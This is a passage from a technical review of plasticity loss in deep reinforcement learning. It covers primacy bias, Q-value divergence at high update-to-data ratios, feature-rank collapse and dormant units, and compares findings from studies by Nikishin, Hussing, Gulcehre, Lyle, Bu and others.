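With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and K = 1,000 gradient steps, the error along a direction falls to a thousandth of its initial size only if the direction's eigenvalue λ is at least 0.69. If the eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller, 93 per cent of the error remains. When most eigenvalues are below the threshold, the network can learn a new task only if its initial errors lie along the few directions with eigenvalues above it.

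Prakash and colleagues trained a network on a long series of two-class image problems. At the start of task 50 the loss curved in many directions, but by task 300 most of the eigenvalues that measure this curvature were close to zero. Networks with more eigenvalues above a threshold at the start of a task reached higher accuracy on it. Prakash and colleagues argue that this loss of curvature is more basic than churn, because learning can fail even when the outputs are stable.

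Their theory holds fixed which ReLUs are on for each input, so it cannot explain how units die. It is consistent with Lyle and colleagues' 2023 finding that gradient descent made the largest eigenvalues grow faster than random steps of the same length did. Large eigenvalues require a lower learning rate, which further slows learning along the flat directions. However, sharpness alone does not fully explain the damage. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that resets outperformed an optimiser designed to reduce sharpness, even though the resets left the curvature much higher. Tang and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both studied sequences of distinct tasks, so applying their accounts to a single task at a high update-to-data ratio is an extrapolation.

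### Collapse without a replay buffer

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several passes over it and discards it instead of keeping a replay buffer. Its policy network does not learn to predict bootstrapped values, but its objective still changes with every batch. Moalla and colleagues nevertheless found that the policy network's feature rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests on simulated robots. The robot tests included both tanh and ReLU networks.

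More passes over each batch made the rank fall sooner, much as a higher update-to-data ratio does for DQN. In longer runs, the rank collapsed regardless of the number of passes. At worst, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so only the output biases had any effect and the policy chose actions with the same probabilities in every state. The network's error on random targets rose sharply around the time of the collapse, and performance did not recover.

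PPO is meant to prevent such sudden changes by stopping training on an action once its probability has moved too far from what it was under the previous policy. But if the features of two states point in the same direction, an update for one state also changes the policy in the other. This safeguard then fails because training on the first state continues to push the policy in the second past the limit.

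Moalla and colleagues also tested the stale-optimiser explanation by clearing Adam's averages of the gradient and squared gradient after each batch, or by making the second average adapt as fast as the first. On Atari, both changes raised the feature rank but did not prevent collapse. Juliani and Ash (2024) ran a broader set of on-policy experiments in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that plasticity loss was pervasive when the environment changed, and that several remedies from other settings did not work.

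Keeping units active does not always preserve a network's ability to learn. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, a version of PPO kept almost all its units active by reinitialising dormant ones, but its neural tangent kernel still lost rank in a maze task and in two control tasks that reversed the effect of the agent's actions.

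## How value estimates diverge under many updates

Researchers disagree about why a critic fails when it is updated many times on little data. One explanation is that it overfits its first transitions and then can't learn properly from later ones. Another is that its Q-values grow far beyond any possible return, so that they are wrong even for the transitions it has trained on most. Measuring the accuracy of the critic's values on its training data can help distinguish the two, because an overfitted critic should be accurate there, unlike a diverged one.

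### Priming an agent with too little data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named the overfitting account in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms the rest of training. They expected the harm to compound because an overfitted agent acts badly and so collects worse data.

To show the effect in an extreme form, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 transitions and made 100,000 updates on them, a procedure they call heavy priming. With a batch size of 256, this would draw each transition about 256,000 times. The agent then went back to one update per step, but after almost a million new transitions it had still not recovered. The researchers repeated the test with 11 strengths of weight decay, from 0.00001 to 1, and none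 helped.

Nobody would train an agent this way on purpose, but ordinary high ratios also did harm. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems with returns of up to 1,000, SAC's typical return fell from 500 at one update per step to 459 at 9, 301 at 32 and 39 at 256. (These are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs.)

A second experiment tested whether the failing agents had collected poor data. SAC with nine updates per step did badly on the running task, but when Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible return. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not use it, which counts against poor exploration as the main cause. The result does not favour overfitting over divergence, because a critic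 with exploded Q-values would also struggle to learn from good data.

The same paper includes a clear case of divergence. DrQ, a version of SAC that learns from images, severely overestimated Q-values on a task where a two-legged robot must stand up. The values had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. Nikishin and colleagues treated this as a known weakness of TD-learning that resets also fixed, and did not examine whether it explained their other results.

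### Error on held-out transitions

In 2023, Li and colleagues looked for overfitting more directly by measuring the validation TD error, which is the critic's TD loss on transitions held out of training. Most of their analysis used SAC on the simulated fish task, at update-to-data ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20.

Li and colleagues first tested other explanations. They recorded the data from one run of a successful SAC agent with periodic resets, then trained new agents on that recording, adding the transitions in their original order. Agents with higher update-to-data ratios still did worse, although they all received the same data. They did worse again when the recording was shuffled so that the mix of data no longer changed during training. So neither poor exploration nor a changing data distribution can be the whole cause, although the critic's targets still changed in both tests.

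On the shuffled data, training error mostly fell as the ratio rose while validation error increased, which is the usual sign of overfitting. To test how reliable this sign was, Li and colleagues used four measurements to choose among the ratios, then ranked each choice by the return it gave. Ranks ran from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so choosing at random would average 2.5.

| Measurement used to choose the ratio | Average rank, fish task | Average rank, seven tasks |
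|---|---|---|
| Gap between Q-values of the policy's actions and stored actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Bias of Q-values relative to true returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Validation error was by far the best guide on the fish task. The evidence that it is the best guide in general is much weaker, because its lead across seven tasks was only about 0.09 of a rank, with standard errors of around 0.05.

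Li and colleagues also used validation error to control training. Their method, AVTD, trains several agents with different regularisers on a shared buffer and favours the one with the lowest validation error when choosing which acts. The agents have to share a buffer because TD error tends to grow as an agent finds more reward, so an agent that has learned nothing may have the lowest error on its own data. Across 13 tasks, AVTD had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser. Choosing by the Q-value gap instead gave an average rank of 4.96, the worst of the seven.

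These results show that validation error is useful, but not that early data causes the error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that validation error can't establish overfitting and may partly come from actions missing from the buffer. Their critics also had normalised features, which restrain the growth of Q-values, so the study mostly concerns failures that remain once divergence is under control and is less informative about what goes wrong in plain SAC.

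### Repeating the priming experiment

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 transitions with random actions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. Longer priming delayed learning and lowered returns, but the agents could still learn if they had enough time and new data. Nikishin and colleagues reached a different conclusion about recovery, possibly because they used a different task and a tenth as many transitions.

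Hussing and colleagues also tracked the average Q-value of the stored state-action pairs during priming, which started at a reasonable level and then exploded. No correct Q-value in this task exceeds 100, but the axis on their plot of the averages runs from −10 million to 10 million. Overfitting alone would have made the critic accurate on those 1,000 transitions and inaccurate elsewhere, but its estimates were far off even on these transitions, which it had sampled thousands of times.

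The TD error can stay small even when Q-values are greatly inflated. If every Q-value is too high by the same amount C, the prediction is too high by C and the target by γC, so the excess adds only (1 − γ)C to the error. With γ = 0.99, an excess of 1,000 adds 10. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that a critic's values are right, and it helps to compare the Q-values with the largest possible return.

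Divergence also occurred without priming. Hussing and colleagues trained five SAC agents at a ratio of 32 to make a simulated humanoid run. Q-values on the training data diverged at arbitrary times during training, and the critic's loss rose with them. Overfitting to early data does not easily explain this, because it should cause problems early and keep the training loss low. They suggest that divergence depends on how well the buffer covers the possible states and actions, not on how much experience the agent has had.

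The risk of divergence varies a lot between tasks. Hussing and colleagues saw almost no harm from high ratios in some environments, while in others Q-values diverged even at one update per step. Tasks whose early rewards were small and uninformative seemed most prone to divergence. The risk also depends on the network. Bu and colleagues found that critics with layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation often diverged on the simulated robot Walker2d, but with standard 256-unit networks, Q-values stayed bounded there for 40,000 steps at a ratio of 16.

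### From a missing action to inflated values

Hussing and colleagues think that divergence starts with actions that are missing from the buffer. Combined with the way SAC computes its targets, their explanation gives the following loop:

1. The buffer has no transition in which the agent took action a′ in state s′. The critic has to extrapolate, and its estimate of Q(s′,a′) comes out too high.
2. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q-values, so it moves towards a′.
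3. The target for the stored pair (s,a) is r + γQ̄(s′,a′). It now rises, although the reward r is the same as before.
4. The critic's error grows, and so do its gradients. Adam turns these growing gradients into unusually large steps.
5. The same weights produce all the Q-values, so fitting the higher target also raises Q(s′,a′) and the values of other stored pairs. The target network copies the new weights, and the targets rise again.

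New data would normally correct the overestimate, but the agent collects none during priming. Training at an update-to-data ratio of 32 does add data, but only 3,125 transitions for every 100,000 updates.

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, as SAC does, is not enough to break the loop. It protects against overestimates caused by independent errors in the two critics, but both critics learn from the same targets, so their estimates can rise together once those targets start to rise.

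Hussing and colleagues tested the role of missing actions by adding a cloning term to the actor's loss during priming:

mean of ‖a − â‖²

Here a is the stored action and â is the actor's action in the same state. The term keeps the actor close to actions in the buffer, so the critic's targets rely less on extrapolation. Divergence became much smaller but did not disappear, which is fairly direct evidence that actions missing from the buffer trigger most of it. The term isn't much use as a remedy, because an agent that always imitates its past actions explores badly, and there is no way to know in advance when divergence will start.

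The optimiser's role is less certain. Adam's steps are proportional to m/√v, where m and v are its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. If the gradients grow by 1 per cent per step, v lags further behind their growth than m does, and the ratio settles at about 4.2 with the default settings, compared with 1 for constant gradients. Each weight then moves about four times as far per step for as long as the growth continues.

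To separate the effects of the two averages, Hussing and colleagues primed agents with other optimisers. They used exponential linear units (ELUs), a smooth alternative to ReLUs, because ReLUs sometimes destabilised other parts of the agent. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has an average like m but no v, almost eliminated the divergence. RMSprop, which has v but no m, caused more divergence than Adam. This is consistent with the growing-gradient example, where the ratio would be about 4.5 without m.

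This seems to implicate the division by √v, but a simpler explanation could be that the critic trained with momentum alone changed too little in 100,000 updates to diverge. Dividing by √v speeds up learning when gradients are small, and Hussing and colleagues note that Q-values can converge extremely slowly without it. With ReLUs and momentum alone, the actor diverged instead of the critic.

Adam may also limit how fast the values explode. Each weight moves at most a few learning rates per step, so the weights can grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If all three layers of the default critic grow this way, the Q-values can grow with the cube of the number of updates. Four times as many priming updates could then multiply the Q-values by 64. Bu and colleagues point out that Yue and colleagues' analysis of offline critics also predicts polynomial growth under Adam. A simple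 linear critic, by contrast, diverges exponentially.

Nikishin and colleagues found that clearing Adam's running averages without changing the network had almost no effect on DrQ. Adam may still contribute to divergence, because clearing the averages does not change weights that already produce inflated values.

### Weight decay and dropout

General-purpose regularisers helped only partly. Hussing and colleagues primed agents for 100,000 updates with weight decay or dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each update. Both reduced the divergence. With ReLUs, dropout restored a good part of the final return, but agents with weight decay never performed very well. With ELUs, dropout gave much worse returns, and weight decay produced Q-values that were too low for the agent's actual returns.

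Q-values should grow as the policy improves, but weight decay works against this growth even where the data support higher values. The right strength of weight decay also depends on the task, and searching for it takes a lot of compute when every run makes 32 updates per environment step.

Scaling the critic's feature vector to unit length worked much better. The agent made the same 100,000 updates on 1,000 transitions, but its Q-values stayed at a sensible scale and it began to learn as soon as priming ended. Because the agent learned despite the same repeated exposure to early data, this result is probably the best evidence that divergence caused most of the damage in the priming experiment.

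### Rank loss when inflated values crash

After priming, Hussing and colleagues found that in some runs the agent slowly unlearned its inflated Q-values before it made progress. In others, the values dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and these drops were strongly correlated with a loss of effective dimension, their name for the thresholded rank of the features.

Hussing and colleagues plotted three runs with different seeds, each primed with 75,000 updates, and measured feature rank on a sample with ten times as many state-action pairs as features. Rank fell when the values diverged. An agent whose rank did not fall too far recovered it and went on learning once new data contradicted its old estimates, but an agent whose rank fell very low had trouble learning anything further. They suspect that in the worst cases the policy had also collapsed, so the agent rarely saw new data.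 This might explain why Nikishin and colleagues' primed agents never recovered.

The reported correlation does not establish how divergence lowers the rank, but the mechanisms described earlier suggest an explanation. As Q-values inflate, one feature direction may dominate, which lowers the thresholded rank until that direction shrinks again. A crash in Q-values could do more lasting damage because the sudden drop in targets may kill many ReLUs at once.

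Hussing and colleagues distinguish this from implicit under-parameterisation. The distinction seems useful, because a sudden and sometimes reversible loss probably needs a different remedy from a gradual one. The causes still overlap, since divergence also depends on bootstrapping. If the critic were trained on observed returns, its targets would not keep rising.

### Generated data as a test of the account

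If missing actions are the root cause, data about those actions should fix the problem. Voelcker and colleagues tested this with MAD-TD, which adds to each batch a small share of model-generated transitions that use the current policy's actions. They distinguish overfitting, where a critic is inaccurate on new data from the same source, from "misgeneralisation", where it is inaccurate because the current policy chooses different actions from those in the buffer.

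They first show why the difference in actions matters, using a critic with fixed features. Suppose policies Π₁ to Πₙ collected the buffer and the current policy is Π. Let Dᵢ describe how often policy i visited each state-action pair, and let P hold the transition probabilities. Whether learning is stable then depends on the matrix

Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

The first sum on the right describes evaluating each old policy on its own data, which is stable. The second measures how much the current policy differs from the old ones. It is zero if the policies are the same. If they differ, it can outweigh the first sum, and TD updates may then push the critic away from the solution. This condition guarantees stability, but learning may also be stable without it if the features generalise well.

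MAD-TD uses its model to predict only one step ahead, so model errors have little chance to accumulate. The model should also handle actions missing from the data better than the critic does. The actor searches for actions that the critic overrates, so the critic's worst overestimates are especially likely to enter the targets, whereas the model's errors do not arise from this search.

The critics in these experiments already had bounded features and took the smaller of two estimates. Without generated data, their Q-values did not explode, but early overestimates took a long time to fade. With generated data, the early overestimation disappeared on all the hard tasks (simulated dogs and humanoids). The critic's error on the current policy's actions also fell to about the same level as its error on held-out transitions. These results support the account more directly than better returns would,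 because they show that the method corrected the error it was meant to correct.

Voelcker and colleagues compared MAD-TD with SynthER, which trains a generative model on the buffer and adds similar transitions to it, and concluded that simply adding data does not solve misgeneralisation. Returns fell steadily as they made MAD-TD's model smaller, although even one with 64 hidden units gave some benefit.

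Voelcker and colleagues also looked for signs of primacy bias, which is overfitting to early data. Resets barely improved MAD-TD, but BRO, a SAC-based agent with a large regularised critic, performed poorly without them. If primacy bias had been holding MAD-TD back, resets should have helped it more. They caution that the result may not extend beyond these tasks, which have frequent rewards and let the agent keep all its data in the replay buffer. Much of the evidence for plasticity loss comes from DQN on Atari, where rewards may be less frequent and the agent may have to discard old data.

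When Voelcker and colleagues raised the ratio, they made more updates only to the actor and critic. They still updated the encoder, which turns observations into an internal state for both networks, once per environment step, because this made learning much more stable. The encoder also learned from predicting the next state and reward. MAD-TD therefore shows that a critic can cope with many updates when its representation changes slowly, but it does not show that the representation itself could be updated that often without collapsing.

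Model-generated data can also lower performance. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) studied methods that train an off-policy agent on transitions from a learned model. These methods did well on the Gym benchmark, but the generated data significantly lowered performance on most DeepMind Control tasks. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failure of one such method to two faults in its model. Rewards and state changes had mismatched scales, so the model learned rewards poorly and the critic underestimated values. The model also predicted the change in state instead of the next state, which made the generated transitions less reliable. MAD-TD's benefit thus depends on an accurate model, though its small share of generated data probably limits the damage when the model is wrong.

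A similar problem can occur in agents that plan ahead, where a planner chooses the actions and collects the data but the critic's targets use a separate policy. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that a policy acting on its own would visit states whose values are overestimated, and the resulting data would correct the estimates. A planner may never visit those states, so the errors can persist even though the agent keeps collecting data online.

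### What overfitting still explains

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that research on plasticity has largely moved from early overfitting to causes that are easier to measure, such as dead units, growing weights and loss of rank. Some failures occur at high update-to-data ratios even when Q-values stay in a sensible range, as in Li and colleagues' fish task. Hussing and colleagues found that their normalised agents did slightly worse at a ratio of 32 than at 8, and that reinitialising only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance. Some of the remaining problem therefore seems to lie outside the critic.

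*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* studies well-regularised critics in BRO and a similar agent, SimbaV2, with layers of 256 to 4,096 units. On a task where a humanoid robot crawls, larger batches lowered the training TD error at every width. But in critics with 256 or 512 units per layer, validation error stopped improving or got worse as the batches grew. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

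The paper calls this TD-overfitting, but it differs from ordinary memorisation. The wide critics had lower error than the narrow ones on both training and held-out data, even though a wider network can memorise more. The paper's explanation is that a narrow critic has to use the same features for many different state-action pairs, so fitting some targets more precisely disturbs the fit to others.

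To test whether the targets were responsible, the researchers trained a second, "passive" critic alongside the main one to match the main critic's targets without influencing them. The passive critic's validation error depended more on the quality of those targets than on its own capacity. When the main critic was narrow, the passive critic had a high validation error whatever its width. When the main critic had 2,048 units per layer, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 units per layer fit its targets well, and their validation error fell during training.

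Tuning can often control this kind of overfitting. Rybkin and colleagues, for example, used smaller batches and lower learning rates at high ratios. Smaller batches make each update less precise, which stops the critic from following poor targets too closely. The same adjustment might also slow divergence, so an improvement does not show whether the agent was overfitting or diverging.

Divergence also can't account for the unequal use of old and new data, which would remain even if every Q-value were correct. Kang and colleagues argue that resets do not remove primacy bias, because the reinitialised network trains on the same buffer, where older transitions still dominate the sampling. Suppose an agent with a ratio of 32 and a batch size of 256 resets at step 200,000 of a 500,000-step run. By their formula, the new network trains on each transition from before the reset about 7,500 times,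 but on one that arrives at step 400,000 only about 1,800 times. The reset evens out training among the transitions collected before it, but the newest data still get the least.

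## Whether lost rank causes poor performance

Low rank and poor returns appeared together in many of the experiments so far, but the same runs usually had other faults, such as inflated Q-values or dead units. Kumar and colleagues called the association strong but did not claim that lost rank was the only problem. Gulcehre and colleagues tested the stronger claim that falling rank causes falling returns, which they called the "rank collapse hypothesis", in offline reinforcement learning.

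A correlation between rank and return doesn't show that lost rank causes poor performance, because a third factor might lower both. If rank falls well before returns do, the poor returns did not cause the loss of rank, but a third factor could still have caused both. An experiment that changed only the rank would settle the question, but in practice anything that changes the rank, such as a different activation function or a reset, also changes how the network learns.

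### Narrow and broad sweeps

Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN and related agents on fixed datasets from Atari, DeepMind Lab (3D navigation tasks) and bsuite (small diagnostic tasks), and compared each network's thresholded rank with its return. With one algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates, Atari agents with higher rank tended to have higher returns. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank had returns as good as the best in the first, narrower set of runs, and some with high rank had poor returns.

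The correlation between rank and performance depended heavily on the activation function. In 256 configurations of offline DQN on the Atari games Asterix and Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank outscored the rest by 0.09 on Asterix and 1.15 on Gravitar, on a normalised scale. For tanh networks, the differences were only 0.01 and 0.19. The researchers call these differences treatment effects, but they sorted finished runs by the rank reached rather than assigning ranks, and they acknowledge that other factors may explain the differences. One such factor in ReLU networks is the number of dead units, which correlated strongly with low rank at the end of training.

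Offline DQN with ReLUs went through up to three phases. In the first, rank fell within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learned simple behaviour. In the second, rank rose and levelled off as returns improved. In the third, which not every run reached, rank fell again (often to 1), many units died, and returns often collapsed.

A low rank can therefore mean that a network has learned very little or that it has trained for too long. In a sweep of 12 learning rates, agents with the lowest rates had a low rank because they were still in the first phase, while agents with the highest rates had a low rank because they had reached the third. On IceHockey, where the dataset came from a poor player, DQN never left the first phase. Any correlation that pools such runs depends on how many come from each phase.

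Rank also predicted performance poorly across training methods. Behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the actions in the dataset, kept a much higher rank than DQN at default settings, but DQN got higher returns. This comparison is not quite fair, because a cloned policy can't do much better than the player it copies. DQN's low-rank network was also more robust to shifted and rescaled images.

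In another experiment, returns collapsed without any loss of rank. The researchers trained an agent online for 50 million frames, froze its policy, and then trained a copy of the network on new data collected by the frozen policy. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed level but its returns fell sharply. When the copy learned from observed returns instead, its rank rose and its returns still fell, though less on most games.

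Error in the estimated values is one likely cause of both low rank and poor returns. On most of the Atari games, networks with lower rank also had larger value errors. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the third phase begins when the critic bootstraps from actions missing from the data. In that case, bad targets could both lower the rank and hurt returns.

### How few directions an agent needs

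A weaker claim is that an agent needs some minimum rank to learn. Lyle and colleagues compared numerical feature rank with scores on the Atari games where Rainbow falls short of human players. The results fell mostly into two clusters, with low-rank agents scoring less than half the human average and high-rank agents tending to do better. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently high rank appears to be necessary for progress.

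They also describe one run on a version of Pong with no penalty for losing a point. The agent's features collapsed early, and it solved the game only after they recovered. This order of events fits the claim, but features tend to shrink when an agent finds no reward, so the first rewards may have both restored the features and started the learning.

High rank was not sufficient for good performance. On Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, Rainbow did not make consistent progress, even with a regulariser that usually raised its rank. Lyle and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they doubt it was the kind of collapse their regulariser can prevent. An agent may also fail because it explores badly or assigns credit to the wrong actions.

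Gulcehre and colleagues' successful low-rank agents do not necessarily contradict this, because uniform shrinkage of the features lowers numerical feature rank but not thresholded rank. A network whose features have all shrunk to zero can learn almost nothing, so some minimum rank is necessary, but how high it is remains an open question. Gulcehre and colleagues found poor performance only when rank was severely low. Moalla and colleagues likewise found that in PPO, features and performance are linked mainly near collapse, although the features deteriorate well before that.

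Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested small numbers of directions by building the limit into the network. If z is the encoder's output, with D entries, the rest of the network receives only

h = Bᵀz, with BᵀB = I

where B is a random D × k matrix that stays fixed throughout training. The vector h has k entries, so this layer can never have a rank above k. Across DQN, PPO and PQN (a version of Q-learning without a replay buffer), returns usually matched or exceeded those of the unrestricted agent once k passed a small threshold that depended on the task. PPO learned to control a simulated humanoid reliably with k = 8.

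They also prove that if the optimal values are a linear function of the features, V*(s) = Θφ(s), then k only has to equal the rank of Θ. For a critic with one output, Θ is a single row, so one direction is enough. The optimal value function could itself be the only feature. So if additional directions matter, it must be because they make it easier to fit other targets later.

Performance also depended on more than the number of directions. When Todorov and Sabatelli replaced B with a random Gaussian matrix of the same size, the features grew rapidly and the humanoid agent did worse, even though k was still 8. These agents did not train at high update-to-data ratios. The layers after the bottleneck may also be nonlinear, in which case the last hidden layer can have a higher rank than k. A network that trains from the start with eight evenly scaled directions may also learn better than one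 that has collapsed to eight.

*Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) compared plain PPO policies with policies that had normalisation and residual connections. The second group's feature rank was higher by 17 to 24 on three simulated walking robots, but both groups could reach comparable returns. The higher-rank policies moved more smoothly, with about half the joint jitter on a simulated Spot robot. The architectures differ in much more than rank, so this is another correlation, and it concerns policies, not critics.

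### Dormant critics that keep learning

Bu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of collapsed features from those of growing Q-values at high update-to-data ratios. They trained SAC, and in some runs TD3, on five simulated robots at ratios from 2 to 16. At least 67 of their 612 runs repeat or continue others. The actor and critics each have two hidden layers of 2,048 units, use no normalisation, and train on batches of 2,048 transitions. Bu and colleagues chose this setting as a stress test because critics this large diverge often enough to allow comparisons between seeds.

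Bu and colleagues automatically stop and flag a run if the critic's loss exceeds 100 million, the batch average of |Q| exceeds 1 million, or either becomes non-finite. In 155 of the 157 flagged runs, the loss crossed its limit first, typically when |Q| was in the hundreds of thousands.

On HalfCheetah at a ratio of 16, 78 per cent of the units in the median critic's last hidden layer were dormant after 30,000 steps, and the critic's entropy-based rank was 69 per cent below its peak. The guard flagged none of the 32 runs. In seven runs of 60,000 steps, the median return rose from about 25 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to 426 at the end, while |Q| stayed in the hundreds.

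A critic can evidently keep learning with most of its units dormant, but the remaining 22 per cent of a 2,048-unit layer is about 450 units, more than the 256 in a standard SAC critic. Most of the rank also disappeared at the very start, when the median fell from about 415 with untrained weights to 120 at the first measurement after learning began. By step 30,000 it was only about 5 per cent below its highest value since that first measurement. Gulcehre and colleagues saw a similar harmless drop in their first phase. HalfCheetah is therefore a weak test of whether a critic can lose rank after it has learned something and still improve.

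The other tasks are more informative on that point. The table gives medians for SAC at a ratio of 4. Rank and dormancy are measured at 30,000 steps, and the last two columns at 80,000.

| Task | Rank lost since learning began | Dormant units | Runs flagged | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1% | 41% | 0 of 16 | 662 |
| Humanoid | 5% | 47% | 0 of 12 | 529 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 77% | 0 of 12 | 948 |
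| Walker2d | 24% | 82% | 31 of 64 | 449 |
| Ant | 90% | 51% | 11 of 32 | −37 |

Rank loss after learning began was largest in the two tasks where critics diverged. On Ant, where it reached 90 per cent, no run ever had a positive return, whether or not the guard flagged it. Returns are scaled differently for each robot, and Ant may be hard to learn in 80,000 steps for other reasons. Still, the rank collapse hypothesis predicts this pattern, and dormancy does not show it.

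Bu and colleagues also ran four HalfCheetah seeds for 200,000 steps at an update-to-data ratio of 16. Two finished at their best return, and a third finished about 9 per cent below its best. The fourth reached 932 but ended at −355. Its |Q| grew to 6,240, whereas the other three never exceeded 306. The guard did not flag this run, so an agent can lose everything it has learned without meeting their definition of divergence.

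### What early measurements predict

On Walker2d and Ant at a ratio of 4, runs that differed only in their random seed diverged at very different times. Bu and colleagues tested whether measurements from the first 15,000 steps could predict which runs the guard would flag by step 80,000. Their main measurement, g, is the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000. They held out one seed at a time, fitted each prediction rule on the others, and applied it to the held-out seed. The scores below estimate the chance that a rule ranks a flagged run above an unflagged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

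| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Q-values (g) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Current size of Q-values | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Rank lost since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The growth rate also predicted the order in which runs would diverge. Among pairs whose order was known, it correctly predicted which run the guard would flag first 78 per cent of the time on Walker2d and 98 per cent on Ant. Dormancy did not help predict the order. Its scores are below 0.5 because leaving out one seed at a time lowers the score of an uninformative measurement. Without that fitting step, they are 0.53 and 0.43.

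Lost rank, however, predicted divergence as well as Q-value growth did on Walker2d and nearly as well on Ant. Rank loss after learning began also rose with g, with rank correlations of 0.59 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Ant. These results distinguish growing Q-values only from dormancy and the initial drop in rank, although the paper's title contrasts growing |Q| with recoverable rank collapse.

More frequent measurements also did not establish whether rank or |Q| changed first. Bu and colleagues recorded both every 500 steps in 24 flagged runs at ratios of 8 and 16. They took a baseline early in the last 10,000 steps before the flag and looked for the first clear departure from it. |Q| departed in all 24 runs, a median of 6,310 steps before the flag. Rank departed in only 14, a median of 500 steps after |Q|, but the confidence interval for that gap runs from 500 steps before |Q| to 1,000 steps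 after it. In the other ten runs, rank may have stayed level or fallen before the baseline began.

Bu and colleagues describe the growth with a simple model in which every run with the same settings follows one curve, h, at its own speed:

log₁₀|Q|(t) = a + g·h(t)

Here a is the run's starting level. If two runs start at the same level and diverge at the same |Q|, the one with the larger g diverges first. The curve bends downwards, so g alone does not determine when a run diverges. A typical Walker2d run had |Q| near 1,000 at step 15,000 and a slope of 0.16 per 1,000 steps. A straight line from there would reach 200,000, a typical level at the flag, around step 29,000, but the median flag came at about step 60,000. The model also predicts a much tighter ordering than Walker2d showed. It implies that a higher g means more risk of a flag, but after controlling for |Q| at step 15,000, a higher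 g was associated with slightly less risk.

The Walker2d forecast was weaker on new seeds. With g directly as the score, it reached 0.88 on the first 32 runs, which Bu and colleagues had used to choose the measurement window, but 0.72 on the next 32 and 0.75 on a later group. For TD3, the guard flagged no runs at ratios of 4 or 8, and at 16 the Walker2d forecast was not clearly better than chance.

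A more serious limit is that g predicts when the guard will stop a run but not whether the agent performs badly. Among the 64 Walker2d runs, g had almost no correlation with the best return. The median best return was higher in flagged runs (486) than in the rest (424). Only one run finished with an average return below half its earlier best.

The unflagged Walker2d runs were also unhealthy. |Q| passed 10,000 in all 64 runs, far more than their returns could justify, and was still climbing near the end in 30 of the 33 unflagged runs. The flag therefore mostly separates faster from slower divergence. Both groups still learned something, so by the standard applied to HalfCheetah's dormant critics, growing Q-values were also compatible with learning, at least for a while.

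Growing Q-values may also be able to recover. The guard stops every run it flags, so we don't know whether those runs would have recovered. Four unflagged Ant runs continued to 200,000 steps. In each, |Q| peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000, then fell more than tenfold, though it was rising again in three of them at the end. Hussing and colleagues had also seen agents recover from inflated values after collecting new data.

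Even so, stopping runs based on early growth can save computation. Bu and colleagues built a controller that stops a run at step 15,000 if g is above a threshold. On held-out Walker2d runs, it saved 9.9 per cent of all environment steps, about a third of what perfect foresight would have saved. It also saved steps on 21 new seeds. A rule based on lost rank saved almost as much on Walker2d and about 60 per cent as much on Ant, while a rule based on dormancy wasted steps on both.

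The threshold has to be set for each task, because Ant's threshold would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs. Calibration on Walker2d took 4.5 million steps, and the controller would need 584 more runs to save that many. The savings also depend on treating a run as worthless if it diverges before its budget ends, although many such runs had already produced policies as good as those from the other runs.

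Rank has a similar problem when used to choose between offline agents. Gulcehre and colleagues picked DQN's learning rate by taking the network with the highest rank or the fewest dead units, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one. After 2 million updates, the average shortfall on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.24 using rank and 0.45 using dead units. After 20 million, it was 0.40 using rank and 0.25 using dead units. It is hard to know which measurement to trust without knowing how far training has progressed.

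### Changing the network

Experiments that change the network come closer to testing causes. Some penalties that raise rank also improve returns, but they affect training in other ways too. Several other changes raised rank without improving performance. In Gulcehre and colleagues' offline agents, replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by about 67 but did not improve performance. Adding CURL's representation-learning loss with a weight near 1 prevented rank collapse on Atari but lowered returns. Moderate weights had little effect on rank collapse or returns.

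Lyle and colleagues gave the final layer of Rainbow more directions without changing how the rest of the network learned. They joined the outputs of a random, untrained network to Rainbow's learned features and trained the final layer on both. Scores stayed about the same as for ordinary Rainbow, so a simple shortage of directions does not seem to have held the agent back. Random features may also be too unrelated to the values to help much.

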